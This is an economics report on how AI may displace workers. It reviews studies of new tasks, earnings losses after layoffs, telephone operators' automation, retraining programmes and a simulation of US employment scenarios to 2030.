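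These figures already account for any extra software the firms decided to produce, so in the first year, growing output did not make up for the junior work that Copilot saved. The study covers large firms up to June 2025, before the best coding agents, and some of the people these firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. New demand for software could also take longer than a year to develop. But the growth in demand needed for cheaper code to create more junior jobs has not yet appeared.

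### Spending the savings elsewhere

When a product gets cheaper and customers buy only a little more of it, they have money left over. In Bessen's model the price covers only wages, so spending on cloth always equals the pay of the people who make it. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment and spending both fall by 14 percent. Customers who used to spend $100 million on cloth now spend $86 million, and the $14 million they save equals the wages the industry no longer pays. If they spent it all on services whose price also covers only wages, at the same pay per worker, other industries would create as many jobs as the cloth industry lost.

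With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 16 percent more on the product and therefore less on everything else. Part of the industry's job growth is then offset by lower employment in other industries.

Only part of the money goes directly into pay. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, so $14 million of new spending would support roughly $8 million in wages at first. The rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines and companies, who spend some of it. If a firm keeps its price the same and takes the saving as profit, jobs elsewhere depend on what its shareholders do with the money.

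Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found signs of such offsetting growth inside firms. Between 2010 and 2023, employers' demand fell for the tasks most exposed to AI, but firms that used AI became more productive and grew. This growth raised their demand for other work, so the overall effect on employment was small. Most of this period came before generative AI, when AI could replace fewer tasks. Korinek and colleagues expect a similar shift between occupations. In all their scenarios, employment moves from office work to jobs such as construction, where wages also grow faster than they would without AI.

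This kind of replacement work can appear fairly quickly because it is mostly in occupations that already exist. A restaurant with more customers can hire a waiter within weeks. But displaced workers cut their spending at once, while the savings may take a year or more to reach customers. And if a million customers each save $14, the resulting jobs are scattered across the country, and few will be near the people who lost theirs or require the same skills.

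### New tasks and the balance with automation

Spending can shift for a long time without helping workers much if machines keep taking over tasks in every industry. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks done by people or machines, and identify three effects of technology on workers. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs and raises output, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks in which people have an advantage bring work back (the reinstatement effect).

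Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of it in wages. Automation then takes over tasks that paid workers $6 million, so wages fall from 60 percent of the industry's value to 54 percent. Output would have to grow by 11 percent for total pay to recover. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced, output will hardly grow, so automation that saves little money can be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. New tasks worth $6 million in wages would restore total pay without any growth.

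Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to estimate how automation and new tasks have changed the demand for labour. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.5 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by about 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by only about half as much.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Automation and New Tasks" infers changes in tasks from the share of each industry's income that goes to labour. It removes the part of the change in that share that wages and the cost of capital could explain, and attributes the rest to tasks. It counts a fall in the remainder over a five-year period as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If automation cuts an industry's labour share by 3 points while new tasks add 2, the method records 1 point of displacement and no reinstatement. It therefore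 understates both, and its estimate of the net effect is more reliable than the split.

The labour share can also fall for other reasons, such as rising profits in industries with little competition, and the method would count some of that decline as automation. Still, research that measures new work differently supports the basic finding that the balance turned against workers after the 1980s.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

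The US Census Bureau uses an index of about 30,000 job titles to classify the jobs that people write on their forms. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions to find the titles added each decade, such as "airplane designer" in 1950 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010, excluding rewordings of old titles. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in factory production.

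The 60 percent figure is an estimate, because the census doesn't publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 percent of its workers did new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, instead used confidential records of the job titles people wrote down. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 percent of workers had a title added since 1970, whereas the older method would have given about a third. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though perhaps by less, because it includes older titles that have had more time to attract workers.

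Automation does not necessarily create new job titles. In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that do an occupation's tasks from inventions that extend what it can produce. New titles appeared in occupations with many inventions that extended output, such as solar panels for electricians. Inventions that did the work themselves reduced employment and produced no new titles. The losses from automation have grown since 1980 while the gains from output-extending inventions have not, although the measures are too rough to estimate by how much.

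### How slowly new work arrives, and who gets it

Job titles added since 1970 account for 18.3 percent of workers, a gain of about 0.4 percentage points of the workforce a year. If AI displaced 6 percent of the labour force in two years, it would remove work about eight times as fast as new titles have added it. Growth in existing occupations could fill part of the gap, and the creation of new work could speed up.

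Automation can quickly reduce employment in a single occupation. AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switches, one U.S. city at a time, between 1920 and 1940. Local employment of operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of each changeover.

New work can appear faster when demand rises suddenly. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in counties that had not previously had unusual amounts of new work. By 1950, the share of workers in job titles added since 1930 was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, and prewar residents got much of this work. The gain was small compared with the national average share of 7.2 percent.

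Displaced workers often have a poor chance of getting newly created kinds of jobs. Autor and colleagues found that people under 30, graduates and city residents are the most likely to hold these jobs, even within the same detailed occupation. Only 7.2 percent of people in older kinds of jobs in 1940 had moved into new ones by 1950, while 19 percent of those who already had a new kind of job in 1940 were in one ten years later, so experience in new work seems to lead to more of it.

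Before 1980, much of the new work was middle-wage factory and office work that suited people without degrees. Since then, new work has mostly been professional, and for people without degrees it has mostly been in lower-paid health and personal services. A ride-hailing driver who loses work to robotaxis is therefore more likely to find a new job in home care than in maintaining AI systems. Young programmers are the kind of people who usually get new work, but firms would have to create that work in other fields or at a more senior level than the jobs these programmers have lost.

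New technologies also take years to spread beyond big cities. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, the most common technology is 34 years old in the densest 1 percent of American cities and 48 years old in the less dense half of the country. A translator in a small town may have to move or wait a long time for new work.

### Counting new AI-related work in 2026

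Nobody has a good count of the jobs that AI has created. The Census Bureau last updated its list of job titles in 2018, so Autor and colleagues' data can't include any title that has appeared since ChatGPT's release. The Bureau adds a title only after its staff have seen it repeatedly and managers have judged it distinct and common enough, which can take decades. "Mental-health counselor" entered the list in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, although people had done both jobs long before.

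The index has included "artificial intelligence specialist" since 2000. Someone who builds AI agents in 2026 and describes the job in similar words would probably match that title, so their work would count as 26 years old rather than new. Many other new AI tasks, such as checking AI drafts as a paralegal, are part of existing jobs, so no list of titles would show them.

Studies of AI and employment start from existing occupations because those have employment data and exposure scores, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out. They are therefore better at finding job losses than job gains.

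Existing counts cover only particular kinds of work, such as building chatbots for freelance clients or servicing robotaxis. Raymond and Dillon's data show junior hiring moving towards technical jobs that involve less coding. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into jobs consisting largely of coding, and the estimates imply that adopting Copilot cuts that share to 52 percent. Most of that change comes from fewer coding hires, so it is weak evidence of new work. Autor and colleagues propose directly analysing what people write on census forms, which could find new kinds of job much sooner.

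### Could AI take the new tasks too?

New tasks help workers only if people, rather than machines, do them. The economist Daniel Susskind has argued that machines could keep taking over tasks until little is left for human labour. Wassily Leontief made a similar argument in 1983, comparing workers to the horses that tractors replaced on farms.

Labour's share of income has both risen and fallen, and the variety of jobs has grown. Autor and colleagues argue that if automation only removed tasks, the share would have fallen steadily and people would have crowded into fewer kinds of work. They explain the actual pattern by the expertise that new work requires, which few people have at first. Workers in technology-related job titles added between 2000 and 2018 earn about 9 percent more than similar workers in jobs that existed in 1970. The premium is about 4 percent for titles added in the 1980s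 and 1990s, and it has disappeared for those added in the 1970s.

The historical record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. A mechanical telephone switch could only connect calls, so people kept any new task until someone invented another machine to do it. AI systems can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it, and they improve as people write down how to do it. People may therefore not keep new work for long if it is done on a computer and has checkable results, because AI improves fastest at that kind of work.

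People probably keep an advantage in new work while little has been written about it, and for longer where the law requires or customers prefer a human. That advantage has to last long enough to make the training worthwhile. If training for a new occupation takes two years and AI takes over the occupation one year later, a displaced worker gets one year of work for two years of training. Few people would accept that if they knew in advance, and few employers would pay for the training.

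## What displaced workers lose and how they find other jobs

Most displaced workers find another job, but many earn less for years afterwards, and those who have to change occupation usually lose the most. AI could force many people to change occupation, because it can take over the same tasks at every employer in a field within a few years. A laid-off worker may then find no other firm that offers their old job.

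### Earnings after a layoff

Much of the research on displaced workers' losses follows the method of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). The study used Pennsylvania's administrative records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during a mass layoff. To estimate what they would otherwise have earned, it used the earnings of workers with similarly long service who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings started falling behind about three years before they left, as their firms ran into trouble, and dropped sharply at the layoff. Five or six years later, their earnings were still about 25 percent lower than they would have been.

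A displaced worker who would have earned $60,000 a year still earns about $15,000 less long after finding a new job. Even people who found work at similar firms lost a lot.

Workers lose more earnings when they are laid off in a slump than in better times. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting future losses at 5 percent a year. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years for men laid off when it was above 8 percent.

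Faster displacement can therefore do harm that unemployment figures don't capture. If a wave of AI displacement pushed unemployment from 4 percent to above 8, each displaced worker might lose about twice as much, including people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison with recessions isn't exact, because most industries stop hiring at once in a recession, while an AI boom might create construction jobs as it eliminates office jobs. The 4 percent unemployment rate in November 2026 suggests the smaller loss, but hiring is unusually slow for such a low rate, so people who lose jobs now may lose more.

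These studies mostly describe people with years of service, who have the most to lose. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research on young American men, whose earnings after displacement were 18.3 percent lower at first and 9.1 percent lower five years later. Even a smaller loss early in a career can add up to a lot of money, because it may also slow later raises.

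### Why changing occupation costs more

Someone who moves to the same job at another firm loses any seniority pay and the value of what they knew about the old employer. Someone who changes occupation also loses much of the value of skills that took years to learn. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) finds that the cost of job loss falls mainly on workers who end up in a lower-skill occupation. These moves are more common in recessions, and workers who make them then lose more. Huckfeldt argues that employers get choosier when they have many applicants, so some people give up on their own field and look for less skilled work.

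Technology can push people out of their occupation. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements were changing in each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lack the newly required skills move to lower-paying occupations where their old skills are still useful.

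A paralegal who has reviewed documents by hand for 15 years may lack the skills that new employers want. The current employer knows the paralegal's strengths and can teach new software gradually, but a new employer may only consider people who have already supervised AI review. The skills gap may do little harm until a layoff, when it could make finding another job much harder.

Displaced workers who change occupation don't always lose earnings permanently. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which those who moved into more skill-demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. New work for people without degrees has mostly been in lower-paid services since 1980, so many displaced workers without degrees would be in the group that never caught up.

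Unemployment estimates don't include this part of the cost. In the model Korinek and colleagues use for their scenarios, for example, a displaced office worker who becomes a builder immediately earns the same wage as other builders. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out lost tenure and skills.

### What happened to telephone operators

The replacement of American telephone operators is one of the few cases in which a machine abruptly eliminated most jobs in a large occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 switched to dial telephones by 1940. Cities switched at different times, so the researchers could compare operators whose exchange had closed with those whose exchange hadn't.

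They also had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, and they used family trees from a genealogy website to trace the many who had married and changed their names. They matched each operator with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than women in the matched comparison group to be working as operators ten years later. A switch to dial reduced this gap by about 8 points, or a third. The effect is small compared with the loss of jobs because most operators were young and would have left within ten years anyway.

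Operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, did worst. Ten years after the first census, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than operators of the same age in cities that hadn't switched. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would have had without the switch. Older operators were also somewhat more likely to move to another city.

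A census taken every ten years doesn't show what happens to workers in between. A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, described by Feigenbaum and Gross, surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards. In total, about two thirds of the women had jobs, similar to the share of displaced American workers who had jobs in January 2026.

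Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. After a city switched, the share of women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs hardly changed, although far fewer of them were operators. More became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or took lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as firms finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

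The finding that young women's employment didn't fall is less certain than it sounds. Operators had made up only about 2 percent of their jobs, and the margin of error is wide enough that their overall employment could have fallen by about the number of operator jobs lost. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes such a drop less likely.

The operators' experience partly resembles AI displacement, because the machine took over the main task of a common first job. Junior programmers are like the young women who would have become operators, while experienced translators are like the women over 25 who had made a career of the job. If the pattern holds, experienced translators will lose more than would-be programmers who choose another field.

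Telephone operators could find similar work that the new machine couldn't do, such as typing, or move to a city that still had a manual exchange. AI can also do much of the work closest to a translator's, and neither translators nor programmers can avoid it by moving. Feigenbaum and Gross argued in 2024 that most occupations at risk today would disappear less abruptly than operators did. This seems right for paralegals, whose numbers were still growing in 2025, but it is much less certain for occupations where AI agents can already do most of the work.

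### Declining occupations in Sweden

Occupations usually shrink slowly, and workers then lose much less on average. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) used records covering the whole Swedish workforce to compare workers in declining occupations with similar workers in other occupations. According to a 2019 summary of the study, it used old forecasts of employment in each occupation to identify declines that workers couldn't have foreseen. From 1986 to 2013, workers in declining occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings. They earned less when employed, worked for fewer years, and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

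The Swedish estimate, a loss of 2 to 5 percent of earnings over 28 years, equals 7 to 17 months of pay. This average includes everyone in a declining occupation, even people who never lost a job. If 15 percent of the workers lost a quarter of their earnings, as in Pennsylvania, and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be just under 4 percent. The Swedish result is therefore compatible with very large losses for a minority. Workers who earned the least in their occupation at the start lost considerably more than the average.

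Slow decline gives people time to leave when a good opportunity comes up, and lets older workers retire from the job they know. Sweden also spends much more on helping unemployed people than the US does. If AI shrank an occupation by half in five years, fewer people could avoid the loss by moving early or retiring, so losses would probably be at least as large as the Swedish figures.

### Why young people avoid threatened trades

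Young people have more reason than older workers to leave an occupation before it is automated, because they would live with the consequences for longer. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) models an occupation that everyone expects to be automated at some unknown date. Few newcomers want to train for it, so employers who still need workers have to pay them extra, which the paper calls an obsolescence rent.

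Suppose training for a trade costs $40,000. If the trade will last 20 years, extra pay of $2,000 a year covers the cost, ignoring interest. If it will last only five years, newcomers need an extra $8,000 a year. Workers who have already trained don't need the extra pay to stay, but they get it too, because employers have to offer enough to attract newcomers. Pay in the trade therefore rises even as its workforce shrinks and ages.

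Cavounidis and colleagues found that as motor trucks came closer to replacing American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, the number of teamsters fell and their average age and wages rose. The researchers chose this case because self-driving trucks may affect today's truck drivers in the same way.

Ride-hailing drivers are unlikely to see their pay rise before robotaxis arrive, because new drivers need hardly any training and people can keep joining until then. Software engineering takes years to learn, and enrolment in computer science is already falling, which could raise programmers' pay if AI automates their work more slowly than students expect. But a shortage of new workers raises pay only while employers still need people to do the job. Translators' rates have fallen because machine translation already does much of their work.

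When students avoid occupations they expect AI to take over, automation eventually displaces fewer people. But students have to guess which occupations those will be, and if they guess wrong, they give up a good career and employers run short of staff.

### Moving between occupations

Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others, such as construction. About 14 percent of unemployed US workers who find a job switch from one group to the other. In October 2026, 1.87 million unemployed people found work, which suggests that about 260,000 of them switched groups. If half of those switched out of cognitive work, that was about 130,000 people.

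That flow is small compared with what rapid automation could require. If AI displaced 6 percent of the labour force in two years, about 425,000 extra people would lose their jobs each month. If they all had to leave cognitive work, the flow out of it would more than quadruple. Some would find other office jobs, and some would change jobs without becoming unemployed, so the real increase would be smaller.

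The jobs displaced workers can move into depend in large part on how much their skills overlap with what those jobs require. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimate that workers whose skills are 10 percentage points more transferable lose 1 to 4 percent less of their earnings after displacement. The evidence on education is mixed. In one study, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, while those who hadn't finished high school lost 3 percent, perhaps because college graduates had more skills that were useful only to their former employer. But a Swedish study found that more educated workers lost less.

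Licensing requirements make some jobs slow to enter. In most of the US, an electrician needs about four years of apprenticeship to get a full licence, so a displaced programmer can't move into the trade quickly even if employers are short of electricians. Restaurants, shops and ride-hailing apps take people much faster, so displaced workers often end up there. Licences also protect the people who already have them, so the occupations safest from AI can be among the hardest to enter.

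Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44, according to research that Manning and Aguirre cite. Older workers are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation, partly because they have fewer working years left to recover the cost.

People in densely populated areas lose less after displacement, probably because more employers there need their skills. This advantage might not hold when AI causes the displacement. A programmer laid off in San Francisco has many possible employers nearby, but if those employers all adopt the same coding agents, many other programmers there will be looking for work too.

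Savings let people search for longer instead of taking the first job they find. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that after a layoff, Danish households cut their spending by 30 percent of the income they lost and used savings to cover much of the rest. But a longer search doesn't seem to lead to much better pay. In one study, severance pay worth two months of earnings lengthened searches but did not raise later wages much. In Austria, an extra nine weeks of unemployment benefits raised later wages by only 0.5 percent.

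### Measuring who could adapt

Manning and Aguirre combine savings, age, location and skills into an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well an occupation's workers could cope with losing their jobs. The first three components are the savings of the typical worker, the share of workers aged 55 or over, and how densely populated the places are where the occupation's workers live. The fourth is skill transferability:

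transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

The sums run over all the occupations a worker could move to. Similarity compares the skills and activities of the two occupations, and growth is the official projection for 2024 to 2034. The index averages the four components with equal weight and then ranks occupations, so a score of 75 means the average worker in that occupation could adapt better than 75 percent of American workers.

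*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses an index of adaptive capacity that covers 356 occupations. Workers in occupations with high AI exposure tend to score well, mainly because they have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, while 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for capacity. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical work, and 86 percent are women. In another version that covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million workers in this highly exposed, low-capacity group.

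The table shows occupations from their lists that are the same as, or close to, those this report follows.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 82 percent | 29 |
| Legal secretaries | 75 percent | 37 |
| Web developers | 64 percent | 97 |
| Software testers | 60 percent | 97 |

Translators have both the highest exposure and the lowest capacity in the table. Paralegals are not among the 15 highly exposed occupations with the most capacity or the 15 with the least, so they probably score between legal secretaries and software testers. Software developers are also well placed, but computer programmers, whom official statistics count separately, score only moderately because they tend to be older or more specialised. The lists leave out ride-hailing drivers, whose work is exposed to robotaxis rather than to the language models the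 exposure measure covers.

The high scores for software work are of little use for judging beginners, because the index describes the average worker in an occupation. That worker has savings and experience, but a 23-year-old looking for a first programming job may have neither.

The index also assumes that other occupations stay roughly as they are. Suppose a programmer could move into either of two groups of jobs. The first has 3 million jobs with a similarity of 0.9 and is officially projected to shrink by 10 percent. The second has 7 million jobs with a similarity of 0.5 and is projected to grow by 10 percent. Transferability is then 0.60. If AI instead halved the number of jobs in the first group, transferability would fall only to 0.57, although the programmer would have lost half of the best options. Manning and colleagues warn that the evidence behind the index comes from local layoffs,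 and that if AI affects related occupations together, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics.

### Does retraining work?

The main public retraining programme in the US is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which pays for training and job search help. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Among those with enough data, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

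Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1. Half of the score depends on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involves less of the routine work that earlier computers automated. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up about where they had started. The true result is probably worse, because the score leaves out people who didn't find a job. Apprenticeships and other training run with employers had the best results, but only about 2 percent of WIOA training involved apprenticeships. People who get apprenticeships may also already be more employable.

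WIOA participants are often poor or have been out of work for a long time, so part of their gain in pay may have happened anyway. To account for this, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, matched about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who received only job-search help. The two groups had similar earnings before the programme. Among people from occupations with high AI exposure, trainees earned about $1,470 (about 14 percent) more per quarter in the nine months after training.

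Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less. A later version of the study found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed work.

Whether training pays off depends on how long the earnings gain lasts. Training kept people in the programme one or two quarters longer than job search help alone did. For someone who could otherwise have earned $11,000 in a quarter, about the average before training, a gain of $1,470 a quarter takes nearly two years to make up for one missed quarter, and a gain of $3,000 takes less than a year. Hyman and colleagues tracked earnings for only three quarters after training, which is too short a time to show whether most people made up the earnings they missed.

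Their study also ranks occupations by how well workers retrain for AI-intensive work. Legal occupations rank first, and paralegals are the largest group among them. Occupations rank higher when their workers move into better-paid jobs that are more exposed to AI, so a paralegal who retrains as a data analyst would count as a success even if AI took over much of the new job a few years later.

Older programmes give more reason for doubt. According to Jacobs and Canedy, past randomised trials found no clear improvement in employment or earnings. They also cite a ten-year evaluation that found no benefit from training under WIOA, and an estimate that about 40 percent of participants go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. Training can fail because the course is poor, because nobody knows which skills employers will want, or because there are too few good jobs to train for.

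Training capacity is also limited. About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a cost of about $500 million. Even if all of them were displaced workers, the vouchers would cover only about one in twelve of the 2.5 million Americans displaced in an average recent year.

Researchers also disagree about when training helps most. A review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that programmes like these work better when jobs are scarce. Hyman and colleagues found the opposite. Most of the gains in their study came in recent years when employers were short of workers and more willing to hire people from outside the field. If they are right, retraining will help least when AI is displacing many people at once and few employers are hiring.

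## Models of unemployment during the transition

When some occupations shrink and others grow, people spend time out of work as they move between them. Economists have argued since 1982 about how much unemployment such shifts cause. This matters for AI because even a large shift can raise unemployment only a little if many people were changing jobs anyway.

### Do shifts between industries cause unemployment?

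In 1982 the economist David Lilien proposed that unemployment often rises because demand moves from some industries to others and workers take time to follow. Lilien measured these shifts by how unevenly employment grew across industries. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland (2019), in *Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles*, write the measure as:

dispersion = √( Σ sᵢ × (gᵢ − g)² )

Here sᵢ is industry i's share of employment, gᵢ is its employment growth and g is the growth of total employment. If every industry grows by 1 percent, dispersion is zero. If half of all workers are in industries growing by 4 percent and half in industries shrinking by 2 percent, total employment still grows by 1 percent, but dispersion is 3 percentage points. US unemployment tended to be high when dispersion was high, so Lilien concluded that shifts between industries caused much of the rise and fall in unemployment.

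Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz replied in *Cyclical Unemployment* (1984) that a recession can produce the same pattern. Builders and factories usually cut more jobs in a recession than hospitals do, so employment growth becomes uneven even if no workers need to change industry permanently. Job advertisements help to separate the two explanations. If demand had moved between industries, the growing ones should have advertised more jobs, whereas in a recession most employers advertise fewer. *Cyclical Unemployment* found that advertising fell when employment growth became more uneven, which suggests that recessions were responsible.

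A later study, *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, measured shifts by how much stock market returns differed between industries. It attributed an average of about 40 percent of postwar US unemployment to reallocation, but found that slumps better explained much of the variation in unemployment over time. Reallocation therefore seems to cause a fairly steady amount of unemployment but few of its sudden rises.

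Pilossoph (2012), in *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor Reallocation*, offers a reason why a shift of jobs between industries may not raise unemployment. People are always moving between industries in both directions. In an average month, about 10 percent of unemployed Americans were moving between construction and other work, about five times the net movement. Suppose 100 people a month leave construction and 80 enter it. If construction shrinks and the net outflow has to rise from 20 to 60, then 120 people could leave and 60 enter. The number changing industry is still 180, so the larger net outflow causes no extra unemployment.

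In Pilossoph's model, unemployed workers decide each month whether to keep looking in their old industry or spend an extra month moving to another. Their choice depends on pay, the chance of finding a job and personal taste. The barriers to moving add about 0.55 percentage points to US unemployment. Longer searches account for 0.36 points, and the rest comes from workers staying in less productive industries, where firms post fewer vacancies. The 0.55-point estimate is a lower bound, because the model treats everything except construction as one industry.

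Pilossoph then replaced the shocks of the 2008 recession, which hit construction unusually hard, with shocks that hit construction and the rest of the economy more equally. Unemployment among people changing industry rose slightly. Fewer people left construction, but more moved into it.

This reasoning fails when the net shift is larger than the normal movement in both directions combined, because extra people then have to move. A model of AI's effects therefore has to estimate the size of the shift.

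### From automated tasks to layoffs

Korinek and colleagues simulate the US economy month by month until the start of 2030. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (62.4 percent) and all others, and assume that AI affects only cognitive work.

AI first takes over tasks. When it does a task outright, the money that used to pay a worker goes to the owners of the software and computers. Output rises, and a richer economy buys more of the work that AI can't do. The model assumes that everyone has a job once the adjustment is over, apart from normal unemployment, so each worker the other occupations need is one that cognitive occupations lose. For small changes:

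growth in demand for other workers ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- d is the share of performances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI, so m × d is AI's share of all work.
- ψ is the share of AI use that automates work, and 1 − ψ is the complementary share.
- ρ is the number of new human tasks for each automated one.
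- a is the productivity gain where AI is used, in logarithms.
- σ describes how much more of a task the economy uses when the task gets cheaper. It is 0.5, so a task that becomes 10 percent cheaper sees about 5 percent more use.

The first term is the work that passes to machines. The second is the labour that workers save when AI helps them, minus the part that extra demand uses up. In the paper's middle scenario, the terms are 0.0675 and 0.007, so other occupations need about 7 percent more workers. These additional workers equal 2.8 percent of all workers, or 4.5 percent of those in cognitive occupations.

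Cognitive wages then fall, but slowly. Korinek and colleagues calculate the wage that would keep all cognitive workers employed, and assume that half of the gap between it and the actual wage closes each year. If that wage were 20 percent below the economy's common wage, actual cognitive pay would be about 11 percent below the common wage after one year and 15 percent below after two. In the meantime, firms want fewer cognitive workers than they have.

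Firms first stop replacing people who leave, and lay people off only if that is not enough. The layoff rule is:

D = max(0, E − q × ℓ)

The number of layoffs in a month is D = max(0, E − qℓ), where E is the number of workers firms have beyond what they want at the current wage, q is the share who leave voluntarily each month and ℓ is the number employed. Firms therefore lay off workers only when the excess is larger than the number who leave. A group of firms with 10,000 workers normally loses 63 a month to voluntary departures. If the firms want 9,950 workers, they replace 13 of the 63 and lay off nobody. If they want 9,900, they replace nobody and lay off 37.

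People who lose their jobs can search in both groups, but their search counts for less outside their old one:

S_N = μ × U_C + U_N

The total search effort aimed at non-cognitive occupations is S_N = U_N + μ × U_C, where U_N and U_C are the numbers of unemployed people whose last jobs were in non-cognitive and cognitive occupations. The search discount μ is the value of a cognitive worker's search for non-cognitive jobs relative to that of someone with experience in them. Korinek and colleagues estimate μ at 0.17 in normal times, based on how often unemployed people switch between the two groups of occupations when they find work. Search effort for cognitive jobs is likewise S_C = U_C + μ × U_N.

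Finally, a matching function turns search effort and job openings into hires:

H = χ × S × v ÷ (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

H is the number of hires in a group in a month, S is the search effort aimed at that group, and v is the number of openings. The constant χ, about 0.76, measures how efficiently people and openings meet, and ι, which is 1.27, controls how hires respond when one side is scarce. With 1,000 units of search effort and 1,000 openings, employers hire about 440 people. Doubling the openings raises hires only to about 580, because searchers become the scarce side.

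A displaced cognitive worker's monthly chance of finding a job is H ÷ S in cognitive occupations plus μ times H ÷ S in other occupations. If cognitive occupations stop hiring, only the second term remains, and it is very small when μ is low.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. All three start from the same estimate, that AI did 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, and differ in the inputs below.

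| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, share of all work (m) | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those tasks' performances done with AI (d) | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of AI use that automates (ψ) | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Productivity gain where AI is used (a) | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
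| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing workers that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

AI's share of all work reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. To get there, it would have to double about every 28 months, 14 months, and nine or ten months, respectively. The share of American firms using AI has recently been growing fast enough to double in under two years, but AI's share of work can grow faster than that, because firms also use AI for more of their tasks.

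The ratio of new tasks in the modest scenario resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the decades after 1987. The extreme scenario has no new tasks, which would be a sharp break with the past.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
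| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
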